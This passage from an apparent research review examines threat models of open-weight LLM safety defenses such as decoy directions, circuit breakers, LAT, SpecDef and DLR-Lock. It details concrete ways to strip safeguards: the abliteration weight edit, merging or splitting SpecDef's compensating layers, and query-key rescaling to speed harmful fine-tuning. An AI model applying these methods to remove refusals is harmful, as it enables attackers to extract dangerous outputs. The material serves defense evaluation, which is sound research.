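Some defenses for open-weight models allow the attacker to edit the weights, but only in one way. Many recent ones concentrate on abliteration, which removes a model's refusals without any training. Let r be a vector of length 1 that points from the model's average activation on harmless prompts to its average activation on harmful ones. Refusal depends largely on this direction, so the attacker alters the weight matrices W that write to it:

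W ← W − r rᵀ W

After this edit, the matrices' outputs have no component along r. Fine-tuning also subtracts a matrix from W, the gradient times a small step size. An attacker who can make one of these changes therefore has the access needed to make the other. Only the data, computing time or skill that fine-tuning requires could stop an attacker who can make the edit from fine-tuning as well.

*Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) protects a model by misleading the attacker's estimate of r. It rewires a few little-used neurons so that harmful prompts produce a large signal in a direction unrelated to refusal. An attacker who compares averages finds and removes this decoy, which leaves the refusals in place. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the success rate of standard abliteration fell from 85% to 1.8%. An adaptive attacker who estimated a new direction after each removal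 still reached 65%.

One paper assumes an attacker who can read and edit the weights, run any code, change activations and adapt to the defense, but who "does not perform gradient-based finetuning". It argues that most people who strip safeguards from open models use public abliteration tools because they are easy. The thousands of uncensored models already online lend this some support, and a defense that stops the most common attack is worth having. But the argument only covers what attackers usually do, and the paper identifies nothing that would stop one from fine-tuning when abliteration fails.

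Muhamed and colleagues also call the attacker resource-constrained, which could in principle rule out fine-tuning, but this is difficult to reconcile with their own tests. One test uses Heretic, an automated tool that tries 200 different edits and keeps the most successful, while the fine-tuning attacks of Che and colleagues needed at most 16 training steps. Lack of skill is a more plausible barrier to fine-tuning, since Heretic requires no expertise in machine learning. However, the attacker in this threat model knows about the defense and rewrites scripts to get around it. That takes more skill than a beginner has, so the assumed capabilities are inconsistent.

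The same paper's threat model also excludes access to the original model, without the decoys. Whether this is realistic depends on who applies the defense. A developer who hardens a new model can enforce it by publishing only the hardened version. But the paper also proposes the defense for hosting platforms and downstream distributors, who harden models that other people have released. An attacker can then usually download the original and abliterate that instead. All the model families in the experiments, such as Llama, Gemma and Mistral, are publicly downloadable.

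Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, take a different approach to the same attack. They train the model so that its activations on harmful and harmless prompts overlap along r, which leaves the attacker with a poor estimate. Projecting the activations onto r gives one number per prompt. If m_h and m_b are the averages of these numbers for harmful and benign prompts, and v_h and v_b are their variances, the training reduces

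d = (m_h − m_b)² / (v_h + v_b)

Further terms in the training loss preserve which requests the model refuses and which it answers. Across eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, the method had the best average score of seven defenses on a measure that combines safety and answer quality.

The attacker here holds the open weights and has "unbounded offline compute", so neither access nor budget can rule out fine-tuning. Brugere and colleagues call harmful fine-tuning a separate threat with its own defenses and evaluations, and state that they do not test it, though they don't say it is impossible. Their threat model is therefore narrow, but they state the limitation. It gets a milder verdict than the decoy defense only because of a difference in wording, since the decoy paper describes an attacker who never fine-tunes, while this one leaves fine-tuning out of its tests. A developer deciding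 whether to release a model should treat the two results alike.

The reason for omitting fine-tuning also has some problems. Brugere and colleagues justify including prefilling, which is not a form of abliteration, by saying that it requires few resources and is widely available, but fine-tuning on a small dataset meets the same standard. They also justify their choice of attacks by citing Che and colleagues' argument that tampering gives a conservative estimate of what a model can do, but the main evidence for that argument came from fine-tuning.

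A developer also can't leave fine-tuning to the defenses built for it, because these often overlook other attacks. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes RepNoise and TAR as considering only attackers who fine-tune. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports successful jailbreaks of TAR and a similar defense, SEAM, by abliteration and prefilling. An attacker with the weights can pick whichever method the developer left out. ART, a defense against abliteration, is designed as an add-on to a fine-tuning defense, which is closer to what an open-weight release needs, but Brugere and colleagues tested it only on its own.

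Older defenses against abliteration are often even narrower. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse with a full explanation instead of a short stock phrase. Abliteration then lowered refusal rates by at most 10%, compared with 70–80% for the undefended models. They claim only to neutralize abliteration, which is the kind of attack they tested. But an attacker can abliterate a model in several ways, such as estimating the refusal direction r again from other prompts or at another layer, or removing several directions at once. Brugere and colleagues found that no earlier defense had been tested against more than one abliteration method.

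### Public weights and a defender who is still in control

Some defenses work only if somebody applies them after the model's release. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026), a benchmark of tampering attacks, sorts defenses by when they act. Alignment-stage defenses change the model before release. Fine-tuning-stage defenses act while somebody adapts the model, for example by mixing in safety examples or adding a term to the training loss. Post-tuning defenses repair the model afterwards, with more safety training or small edits to the weights.

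Hossain and colleagues point out that the last two assume central control over fine-tuning, which a provider has when it sells fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads data, and the provider runs the training and can add whatever it likes. That threat model is coherent, with the provider's server as the barrier. OpenAI is now winding down its version of this service, however. With public weights, the defense would rely on attackers adding a safety term to their own training runs.

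Such defenses can still be useful for open-weight models, because the person who fine-tunes is not always the attacker. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), distinguishes four kinds of access: planting bad examples in the training data, reading and changing the weights directly, publishing a compromised adapter (a small file of weight changes that other people add to their model), and uploading data to a fine-tuning service. With a planted example or a compromised adapter, the person running the model is the victim. That person has good reason to use a protective training method or scan an adapter before installing it, even if they downloaded the model and no provider is involved.

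Fine-tuning can also damage a model's safety training by accident. Li and colleagues found that this can happen even when the data is entirely harmless, and a company that adapts an open model for its own customers would want to prevent it. A defense that acts during fine-tuning and assumes public weights is therefore coherent when the person doing the fine-tuning wants the model to stay safe, but inconsistent when that person wants harmful answers, which is the case that worries people most about open weights.

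Defenses that act while the model runs have the same limitation. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) test one alongside their main method in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. A small classifier, called a harmfulness probe, monitors the model's activations as it generates text. If the probe classifies any token as harmful, the system stops and returns a refusal. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the better of two probes reduced the average attack success rate over five test conditions from 32.6% to 6.8%. The researchers acknowledge that their attacker does not know about the probe or try to fool it. An attacker with the weights could run the model without the probe.

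### Claims that go beyond the tested attacker

The main method in the same paper, circuit breakers, has a less obvious problem. Che and colleagues tested this defense under the name representation rerouting. Zou and colleagues train the model with two losses. The first pushes the model's activations on harmful text to be orthogonal to what they were before, and the second keeps its activations on harmless text where they were. When the retrained model starts to produce a harmful answer, its activations move away from anything useful and the answer breaks down.

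Zou and colleagues write that the method makes models "intrinsically safer" by removing "their ability to produce harmful outputs". They call it attack-agnostic because it targets the harmful process rather than the attacker's route to it. They do not explicitly promise that the safeguard survives tampering, but a model that has lost an ability should lack it no matter who holds the weights, so readers could easily take the claim to cover open-weight releases.

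The main text has no threat-model section, so readers have to infer the attacker from the experiments. These were unusually broad for 2024. They included ordinary jailbreaks, prefilling, an attack that optimizes the input embeddings directly, and an attack that changes activations to weaken refusal. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the success rate fell from 84.9% to 3.3% for prefilling, from 80.4% to 9.6% for the embedding attack, and from 91.2% to 8.7% for the activation attack. Fine-tuning is absent from both the experiments and the limitations section, which covers only two limits: the method applies only to attackers who want harmful content, and the work focuses on single-turn conversations.

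Zou and colleagues call the embedding attack "an unrealistically strong threat model for LLMs". That is true for a hosted model, but anyone with the weights can carry out the attack on Llama and Mistral, the two models they defended. An attacker who can change a running model's activations can also train it, so the attacker in their tests already has everything that fine-tuning requires.

The coherence test applies only to what a threat model rules out, and the paper never rules out fine-tuning. The problem is a threat-model mismatch, meaning that the defense was tested against a different attacker from the one its claim or its deployment implies. Evidence from Che and colleagues suggests that this mismatch matters. Tampering brought back most of the knowledge that representation rerouting had seemed to remove, so the model had kept the ability and lost only the usual ways of reaching it.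 The claim was also too strong for the embedding attack, which the paper did test. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made a few simple changes to that attack and reached a success rate of 100%.

Latent adversarial training, or LAT, shows how one paper can use two different attackers. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, split the model into a first part f, which turns a prompt x into activations, and a second part g, which turns activations into an answer. During training, a simulated adversary adds a small disturbance δ to the activations so as to make a harmful answer ỹ as likely as possible. The model then learns to give the safe answer y anyway:

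δ* = the δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε that minimizes L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ)

minimize L(g(f(x) + δ*), y) over the model's weights

The limit ε is part of the training method and does not describe a real attacker, because someone who edits activations on their own machine has no reason to keep the changes small.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested the method against jailbreaks using direct requests and five attacks, including prefilling and GCG. Adding LAT to other safety training cut the success rate of prefilling on Llama-3-8B from 48.8% to 6.8%, and that of GCG from 19.7% to 0.9%. None of these attacks changes the weights, but in the unlearning tests, the attacker could fine-tune the model. The researchers removed knowledge of biology and hacking from a model, then trained it on the same two examples for up to 20 rounds. This retraining closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model for ordinary unlearning methods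 and 59.9% for the same methods with LAT.

Based on this result, the paper calls unlearning methods "surprisingly brittle". It says its results support but do not confirm the hypothesis that LAT can remove the circuitry behind harmful behavior. The unlearning experiments are a coherent but small test of open-weight safety. The jailbreak experiments cover only attackers who do not change the weights, even though the research team released the tested models for download. The paper does not explain why it includes fine-tuning in the unlearning tests but not in the jailbreak tests. Perhaps the team followed the custom in each field, since unlearning researchers had been testing for relearning for some time and jailbreak researchers mostly worked with prompts.

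Hossain and colleagues later filled this gap by attacking 21 open-weight models, including versions defended with circuit breakers, LAT and an abliteration defense called ReFAT. They found at least one highly effective tampering attack on each model.

Qi and colleagues recommend that authors either test a general claim against the full range of weight changes or restrict the claim to the attacks they tested. They compare this to how safes are certified, where a TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. RepNoise and TAR come closer to this standard than circuit breakers do, because both papers define their attackers clearly and describe conditions under which the defense fails.

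### The threat models side by side

The table lists the threat models in the order of the four types of conflict, followed by two studies with no conflict. "Mismatch" marks papers that claim more than they test but do not forbid the untested attack.

| Paper or defense | What the attacker may do | What is excluded or untested | Who runs the model | Reason given | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
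| *Revisiting JBShield* | Read weights, activations, gradients and detector settings | Changing the weights or calibration set | Defender, by implication | Worst case for a deployed defense | Coherent on a server, inconsistent for a download |
| Xu and colleagues | Read parameters, gradients and architecture | Fine-tuning, prefilling | Not specified | Focus on the model's own behavior | Narrow but stated |
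| Muhamed and colleagues | Read and edit weights and activations | Fine-tuning, access to the original model | Attacker | Public abliteration tools are the easy route | Inconsistent |
| Brugere and colleagues | Abliterate and prefill, with unlimited computing power | Fine-tuning | Attacker | Separate threat with its own defenses | Narrow but stated |
| Abu Shairah and colleagues | Abliterate | Other forms of abliteration | Attacker | Claim names only abliteration | Narrow but stated |
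| RepNoise | Fine-tune | Pruning and other edits | Attacker | Defense targets fine-tuning | Narrow but stated |
| TAR | Fine-tune, for up to 5,000 steps | Anything beyond fine-tuning | Attacker | Defense targets fine-tuning | Narrow but stated |
| SEAM | Fine-tune | Abliteration, prefilling | Attacker | Defense targets fine-tuning | Narrow |
| Fine-tuning-stage defenses | Supply training data | Training without the defense | Provider or honest user | Provider controls the training | Coherent for these users, inconsistent for a malicious downloader |
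| Harmfulness probes (Zou and colleagues) | Send prompts, optimize text or embeddings | Knowing about the probe, switching it off | Not specified | Left to future work | Narrow but stated on knowledge, inconsistent for a download |
| Circuit breakers (Zou and colleagues) | Prompt, prefill, change embeddings and activations | Fine-tuning | Not specified | None | Mismatch |
| LAT, jailbreak tests (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Prompt, prefill, optimize text with gradients | Fine-tuning | Not specified | None | Mismatch |
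| LAT, unlearning tests (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Fine-tune on two examples | Larger fine-tuning runs | Attacker | Simple attack that works well | Coherent |
| Filters and system prompts | Send prompts and read answers | Weights, gradients, system prompt | Provider | Matches models served through an API | Coherent |
| Perplexity filter (Jain and colleagues) | Send optimized text | Model parameters, moderation model | Provider | People with the weights could fine-tune instead | Coherent |

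The row on filters and system prompts refers to *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), which tests seven downloadable models but specifies, in one sentence about deployment, that the attacker reaches them only through an API. Several other papers specify no such barrier between the attacker and the model.

### How common are these conflicts?

No published review appears to count how often threat models are internally inconsistent. The most likely place for such a count would be *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025), a study of methodological errors in all 72 relevant papers that eight leading security and software engineering conferences published in 2023 and 2024. Two reviewers checked each paper for nine pitfalls, such as leaking test data into the training set or not specifying the exact version of a model, and found at least one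 in every paper.

The nine pitfalls that Evertz and colleagues describe do not include a faulty threat model. The closest is the "surrogate fallacy", in which researchers generalize from the models they tested to others without enough evidence. Evertz and colleagues found it, at least in part or as a likely problem, in 34 of the 72 papers (47%). It resembles claiming that a defense works against a wider range of attackers than it was tested on, but it concerns the choice of models, not what the attacker can do. Many of the 72 papers use language models for other security work, such as finding software bugs, and do not propose defenses. Evertz and colleagues accept that there may be other pitfalls.

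Other reviews describe the problem without measuring it. Li and colleagues write that assumptions about attackers and defenders vary widely and determine whether two methods are comparable. Hossain and colleagues describe a crisis in the evaluation of tamper resistance. According to them, developers often report that their defenses resist thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but when other researchers attack the same kinds of defenses, the best resist only several hundred. Weak attacks may explain that gap as much as badly chosen capabilities do.

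The papers in the table were hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate how common these conflicts are. The selection favors well-known defenses, recent work on open-weight models, and papers that explicitly describe the attacker, and it includes some papers because they illustrate a conflict. A reliable estimate would need a sample of defense papers chosen without regard to their threat models, and at least two reviewers applying the same test to each paper. The reviewers would probably disagree fairly often about whether an author meant to describe an attacker or to limit an experiment.

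## What happens to a defense when the attacker may also edit the architecture?

Anyone who downloads a model gets its weights and the code that runs them, and can change both. Some defenses allow for an attacker who computes gradients and trains the model freely, but work only if the attacker leaves the layer structure unchanged. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces the clearest example, SpecDef (short for spectral deformation), and also proves that attackers can defeat it and related defenses by restructuring the network.

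### How SpecDef stops training

SpecDef leaves a model's answers as they were but makes the model extremely hard to fine-tune. It exploits a limit on step sizes. Curvature measures how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. If c is the greatest curvature in any direction, gradient descent with step size η is stable only if

η < 2/c

With longer steps, each update overshoots by more than the last and the loss grows, which is called divergence. Training normally uses one step size for all the weights, so a single direction with extreme curvature forces tiny steps everywhere, and the rest of the model barely changes.

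A weight matrix stretches its input more in some directions than in others, and its singular values are the stretch factors. Rosati and colleagues prove that the largest curvature of the loss is at least a chosen matrix's largest singular value multiplied by factors that depend on the rest of the network. Unless those factors are close to zero, a defender can create as much curvature as they want by increasing singular values.

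The defender does this once, before release. They choose a few weight matrices and decompose each one as W = U Σ Vᵀ, where U and V only rotate or reflect and Σ is a diagonal matrix of singular values. They then multiply the k largest singular values by a big number α. If T is the diagonal matrix with α in its first k places and 1 in the others, the new matrix is

W′ = U T Σ Vᵀ

On its own, this change would wreck the model. The defender therefore inserts an extra layer directly after W′, with the matrix

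C = U T⁻¹ Uᵀ

C exactly reverses the stretching in W′. Since UᵀU is the identity, C W′ = U Σ Vᵀ = W, so the two layers together compute what the original layer did, apart from rounding. Treating ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model took under 15 seconds, and standard benchmark scores changed by at most about one point, even with α at one billion.

### The same trick with a single weight

Suppose a model has one weight, w = 2, and multiplies its input by w. The input is 1 and the loss is ½(w − y)², where y is the output the trainer wants. The curvature is 1, so any step size below 2 is stable.

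The defender now replaces w with two factors, a = 2,000,000 followed by b = 0.000001. The output is still 2, but the loss is ½(ab − y)², and its curvature in b is

a² = 4 × 10¹²

Stable steps must therefore be below 2/(4 × 10¹²) = 5 × 10⁻¹³.

Suppose the attacker wants the output to be 3. The gradient with respect to b is (ab − y)a = −2,000,000. Rosati and colleagues note that many language models fail to learn with step sizes below 10⁻⁶. At a step size of 10⁻⁶, one update moves b from 0.000001 to 2.000001, and the output jumps from 2 to about 4 million.

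Most people fine-tune language models with Adam, an optimizer that rescales the step for each weight. Its first update moves every weight by roughly the step size, however large the gradient is. This helps, but not enough, because even a step size of 10⁻⁶ doubles b and raises the output from 2 to 4. A step size of 3 × 10⁻⁵, which is normal for fine-tuning, raises it to 62.

In this toy model, a small enough step size solves the problem. At 2.5 × 10⁻¹³, a single update moves b to 0.0000015 and the output to 3. But a real model has billions of other weights with ordinary gradients, and a step size that small barely changes them.

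The attacker can also multiply the two numbers to get 2,000,000 × 0.000001 = 2. This restores the original weight and its curvature of 1, so any step size below 2 is stable again.

### What SpecDef withstood

Rosati and colleagues mostly tested attackers who do not try this multiplication. In their main experiments, they enlarged the top 25 singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers, then fine-tuned with the AdamW optimizer three times per setting. They counted a run as diverged when the model's perplexity on ordinary text doubled, which means the model had become much worse at predicting the next word.

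One test used a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had unlearned hazardous biology. Without SpecDef, fine-tuning raised its accuracy on questions about that subject above 60% within 26 to 120 steps on average, depending on the step size. With α = 10,000, every run diverged at all five step sizes, and accuracy ended at around 20%, no better than guessing. Fine-tuning the model to answer harmful requests was harder to prevent, and it took α = 1,000,000 to make every run diverge.

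Too small a multiplier can help the attacker. With α = 1,000 and the smallest step size, harmful fine-tuning brought the SpecDef model to an average harmfulness score of 0.67 after 33 steps, while the undefended model needed 293 steps to reach 0.62. At least one of the three SpecDef runs also diverged. Rosati and colleagues explain that SpecDef enlarges the gradients, which speeds up training as long as the steps remain stable.

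Because SpecDef relies on curvature, it was also tested against optimizers that account for curvature or for the shape of the weight matrices. Sophia diverged in every run at α = 1,000, and AdaHessian did at α = 10,000. Muon did best, reaching 62% accuracy on the biology questions at α = 1,000 with its largest step size, but it too diverged in every run at α = 100,000. Even Newton's method, which uses the exact curvature, slows down when the curvature changes quickly from place to place, and SpecDef often makes it change faster.

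These are good results, especially since ordinary fine-tuning defeated the earlier defenses that Rosati and colleagues re-tested with different step sizes. But the curvature-aware optimizers, which the paper calls adaptive attacks, adapt only the training rule. They leave the extra layer in place and start from the numbers the defender chose.

### Undoing it by multiplication

Rosati and colleagues acknowledge in their description of the method that SpecDef is "not secure in that an adversary may combine the compensated layers". The attacker finds each inserted layer, multiplies C by W′ and stores the product in place of both. This requires no data or gradients. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, a typical size in an 8-billion-parameter model, takes about as much arithmetic as generating nine tokens with that model.

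Rounding errors shouldn't prevent an attacker from combining the two matrices. The released model has to apply both to produce its answers, so if the stored numbers are accurate enough for the model to work, they are accurate enough to combine. Combining them also restores the standard architecture, whereas the defended model needs a special program because it has layers that ordinary software for Llama models doesn't expect.

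The attacker can defeat SpecDef without changing the architecture by keeping the extra layer and overwriting W′ with W and C with the identity matrix. In the scalar example, this means setting a = 2 and b = 1, which lowers the curvature in b from 4 × 10¹² to 4. So even with a fixed architecture, the defense holds only against an attacker who changes the weights only by running an optimizer from the released values.

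It is incoherent to assume that an attacker can fine-tune a downloaded model but can't edit its weights directly, because anyone who can run an optimizer on a weights file can also write other numbers into it. Rosati and colleagues don't make this assumption about real attackers. Their threat model gives attackers full access to modify the weights and excludes only those who can afford to train a model from scratch or distill a replacement (train a new model to imitate the old one's outputs). They distinguish a "safety regime", without adversaries, from a "security regime", with motivated attackers, and claim practical effectiveness only for the first. The paper is therefore coherent, but its fine-tuning results are not evidence that SpecDef secures an open-weight release.

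### If the defender hides the compensation

A defender might try to hide the compensating factor. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple way to do this in networks that use ReLU, an activation function that sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The defender divides the matrix before the ReLU by a large number and multiplies the matrix after it by the same number. The outputs stay the same, there is no extra layer, and the attacker can't merge the two matrices because the ReLU sits between them.

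Sakamoto and colleagues point out that this version is still easy to break, because the attacker can compare the sizes of the matrices and rebalance them. A defender might instead spread the compensation too widely for anyone to find. Rosati and colleagues think such a version may be possible but did not build one, because they had found an attack that does not require finding the compensation.

Their Theorem 8 concerns a network with n weight matrices whose largest singular value is M. By adding at most (k − 1)n linear layers, the attacker can reduce the largest singular value from M to M^(1/k) without changing the outputs. The idea is to split each matrix into k factors and share the stretching equally among them. For a square matrix,

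W = (U Σ^(1/k) Uᵀ) ⋯ (U Σ^(1/k) Uᵀ)(U Σ^(1/k) Vᵀ)

Each UᵀU between neighboring factors cancels, which leaves U Σ Vᵀ. In the scalar example, the attacker could split 2,000,000 into two factors of about 1,414, three of about 126, or six of about 11. The attacker needs only the enlarged matrix, and it doesn't matter where the defender put the matching 0.000001.

The attack scales well. If training can tolerate singular values up to m, the attacker needs about log M / log m factors per matrix, so the defender has to multiply M by m to make the attacker add one more layer. The added layers have no activation function between them, so the attacker can multiply them back together after training, and the finished model need not be larger than the one the defender released.

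Theorem 7 extends the argument to other defenses. Rosati and colleagues assume that the inputs are bounded and that the activation functions and their derivatives do not amplify much. Under those conditions, unlimited curvature can come only from the weight matrices, so a defense that raises curvature without limit must leave large singular values for the attacker to split. The theorems don't rule out defenses that work in other ways. Theorem 8 also doesn't guarantee that training will succeed after the split, so experiments are needed to test whether it does.

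In the first experiment, Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to one layer of the unlearned Llama model and then fine-tuned it with a step size of 3 × 10⁻⁵. The table shows the accuracy on biology questions, the number of steps and, in brackets, the part of α that remained in each factor, α^(1/k).

| Layers added | α = 100,000 | α = 1,000,000 | α = 1,000,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Diverged | Diverged | Diverged |
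| 1 | 62% after 130 steps (316) | Diverged (1,000) | Diverged (31,623) |
| 2 | 61% after 80 steps (46) | 60% after 100 steps (100) | Diverged (1,000) |
| 3 | 61% after 30 steps (18) | 61% after 30 steps (32) | 61% after 30 steps (178) |

The attack worked whenever the remaining multiplier was 316 or less and failed whenever it was 1,000 or more, so the limit in this setting probably lies between the two. When the multiplier was raised from a million to a billion, the attacker needed one extra layer.

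Defending the whole network forces the attacker to add more parameters, because moderately large singular values in many layers multiply each other. Rosati and colleagues tested this on SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a small model whose safety training ordinarily disappears within 10 steps of harmful fine-tuning. Applying SpecDef to all its layers increased the model from 360 million to 876 million parameters. To undo the defense, the attacker had to enlarge the defended model by a factor of about 4 for α = 100,000, 6 for α = 1 million and 10 for α = 10 million.

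The absolute figures reported with the last case are somewhat lower. The attacker's model had 4.99 billion parameters, 5.7 times the original 876 million, although the count leaves out some layers. Memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. The memory figures match two bytes per parameter, so they probably cover only the weights, and training would need more. Increases of this size in memory and time would not stop a determined attacker with a small model, though they might stop a hobbyist with a large one.

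Both experiments test attacks on the plain version of SpecDef, in which the compensating layers are easy to find. Merging those layers would have taken far less effort and would have shrunk the 360-million-parameter model back to its original size. The measurements therefore estimate the effort needed to break a hidden version, which Rosati and colleagues did not build.

### Rescaling without new layers

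Later in 2026, part of the same team used a similar rescaling to question a different kind of defense, filtering the training data. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) studied two existing models with 6.9 billion parameters each. Developers had filtered hazardous biology out of one model's training data, and that model had seemed harder to fine-tune on the subject than its unfiltered counterpart.

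The rescaling acts on attention, which compares tokens by multiplying a list of numbers called the query by another called the key. If the attacker multiplies the query weights by α and divides the key weights by α, each product stays the same, and so do the model's outputs. But gradient descent now moves the two sets of weights at different speeds. The edit takes a single pass over the file and adds no layers.

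After 293 steps of plain gradient descent on small batches, the filtered model reached 58.5% accuracy on the training questions and the unfiltered one reached 68.9%. With its queries multiplied by 8, the filtered model reached 69.3%. Dividing the unfiltered model's queries by 24 had the opposite effect, raising the median number of steps it needed to reach 60% from 125 to 225, compared with 150 for the filtered model.

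The researchers conclude from this that the apparent tamper resistance was an artifact of how the developers happened to scale the weights. The results are less clear on questions held out of training, where rescaling raised the filtered model's accuracy from 45.3% to 54.0%, still below the unfiltered model's 60.0%. The runs also used only three random seeds, and the theory covers plain gradient descent, so attackers who use Adam may see a different effect. But the experiment does establish that an attacker can change how quickly a model learns without changing its architecture or any of its answers.

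### A defense that expects the attacker to rebuild the network

Sakamoto and colleagues use a threat model without this gap. Their attacker has the published weights, knows how the defense works and may use any strategy, including transforming the network or replacing parts of it. The only limit is the attacker's budget, which must be far below the cost of training an equivalent model from scratch or distilling one from the locked model's outputs. They argue that no defense could withstand an attacker who can afford either.

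DLR-Lock replaces blocks of the network with chains of about 140 thin layers, trained to produce nearly the same outputs. A program that only runs the model can discard each layer's intermediate results immediately, but a program that trains it has to store them or compute them again, so the replacement makes training take much more memory or computation than running the model. An attacker also can't recover the original block by multiplying a pair of matrices, because each thin layer contains a nonlinear step.

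The attacker can reverse the replacement by training ordinary blocks to imitate the chains. Sakamoto and colleagues tested this and found that it takes about as much training as the locking did. Locking Qwen3-0.6B took roughly 2 billion tokens for each block and another 0.8 billion for the whole model. That is a lot of training for one person with one harmful task, but an organized group could do it once and publish the unlocked model, a risk that Sakamoto and colleagues acknowledge.

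Attackers who train the locked model directly face a modest obstacle. The original model reached the locked model's best result with 4.8 times fewer tokens and at least 6.4 times less computation. The locked model never matched the original's best result. A sixfold increase in computation might not deter many people, since the fine-tuning attacks of Che and colleagues needed so little training, although the two studies measured different tasks. The lock also slightly damages the model, lowering its score on a general knowledge test from 40.3% to 36.8%.

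DLR-Lock thus looks much weaker than SpecDef, which made ordinary training diverge within a few steps. But an attacker can undo SpecDef with one matrix multiplication per treated layer, whereas rebuilding the ordinary blocks of a model locked with DLR-Lock takes about as much work as locking it.

Other defenses that add layers also need tests against attackers who rebuild the network. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) describes a layer that lets safe inputs through normally but blocks the gradients of prohibited ones, which prevents training on them. An attacker with the weights will look for a way to remove the layer or replace it with one that gives the same outputs and lets the gradients through. Sakamoto and colleagues argue that such a module must be inseparable from the model and its form learned rather than designed by hand, because otherwise an informed attacker can remove it.

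### Where a fixed architecture is a coherent assumption

When a provider sells fine-tuning as a service, its server prevents the customer from merging layers, rescaling matrices or inserting new ones, so it is coherent to assume that the attacker cannot edit the architecture. But SpecDef is of little use in this setting. A provider who wants no fine-tuning can choose not to offer it, and for a provider who does offer it, SpecDef blocks all training, including the training that customers pay for. Rosati and colleagues list the blocking of all training as a limitation.

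A provider needs a defense that distinguishes harmful from harmless training. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, try to build one by shaping the loss so that harmful fine-tuning runs into flat regions as well as unfavorable curvature. They report that their models mostly remain trainable for other purposes. One of their tests covers a fine-tuning service where poisoned examples are mixed into a customer's harmless data, and it is fair to assume that this attacker can't change the architecture. They also test an open-weight attacker who trains only on harmful data, but that attacker could change the architecture first.

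The second case is accidental damage to the safety training. A company that adapts an open model for its own customers has no reason to look for hidden multipliers, and if its training run diverges, it will notice. Rosati and colleagues also suggest protecting models against learning unsafe behavior because some reward happens to favor it. In both cases the person training the model is not trying to defeat the defense, so the attacker in the threat model is a careless user with standard tools. However, a company that needs to adapt the model will have to remove SpecDef first, which also removes its protection from accidents.

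Rosati and colleagues also say that the need for a large training budget deters attackers with little skill or money. This may be true of a hidden version, but a script that merges the layers of the published version would work for anyone who downloaded it, as public abliteration tools do.

Laws against breaking training locks might deter some people even when the locks are easy to break. *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, a workshop paper by Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues that preceded the SpecDef study, compares training locks to digital rights management, the technical locks on films and software, and to the laws against circumventing them. A company with a reputation to protect might leave the extra layers alone because of such laws, but somebody already planning a serious crime probably would not.

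Special hardware could in principle supply a real barrier, and Rosati and colleagues name hardware attestation, in which a device proves what software it is running, as a direction for future work. A chip that rejects modified models would not be enough. The weights must also be unusable elsewhere, since an attacker who could read them would copy them to an ordinary computer. In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues report that it is feasible to tie a model cryptographically to unique properties of authorized hardware. Their attacker has the parameters and the architecture but no authorized device. A threat model for SpecDef would need to cover customers who own such a device, and specify what stops them from extracting a usable copy of the weights or running their own training code on it.

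## What happens to defenses built only against fine-tuning?

RepNoise, TAR and SEAM are three well-known attempts to make an open-weight model resist harmful fine-tuning. In all three, the developer trains the protection into the ordinary weights before release, rather than adding layers as SpecDef does. Other researchers have since broken versions of all three, both with fine-tuning and with attacks that the threat models leave out. A defense that fine-tuning can break has failed at its own task, but one that breaks only under an attack outside its threat model, such as abliteration, may do what its developers promised and still not make a model safe to release.

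### How the three defenses work

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, started from evidence that safety training leaves a model's harmful abilities in place and merely routes around them, so a little fine-tuning brings them back. RepNoise tries to destroy the internal patterns that harmful answers depend on. Its training minimizes

L_harmless − β · L_harmful + α · D_noise

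L_harmless and L_harmful are the model's prediction losses on harmless and harmful text. D_noise measures how far the activations on harmful text are from random noise. Training therefore keeps the model good at predicting harmless text, makes it worse at predicting harmful text, and makes its activations on harmful text more like random noise.

Rosati and colleagues tested RepNoise by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-chat on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples at three learning rates. A classifier scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1. The undefended model's score rose from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74, while the RepNoise model's score never exceeded 0.13. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that higher learning rates, more data or an unfamiliar set of harmful questions can defeat the method. They leave out pruning, attacks on activations and attacks on how the model picks tokens.

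TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, rehearses the attack during training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, first apply an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning, and then minimize

λ₁ · E_a [ L_TR(a(w)) ] + λ₂ · L_retain(w)

Here a is a simulated fine-tuning attack of 64 steps, drawn at random from a set, and a(w) stands for the weights after that attack. L_TR is low when the attacked model is still safe. The second term preserves the model's other abilities:

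L_retain(w) = E_x [ L(w, x) + ‖h_w(x) − h_0(x)‖² ]

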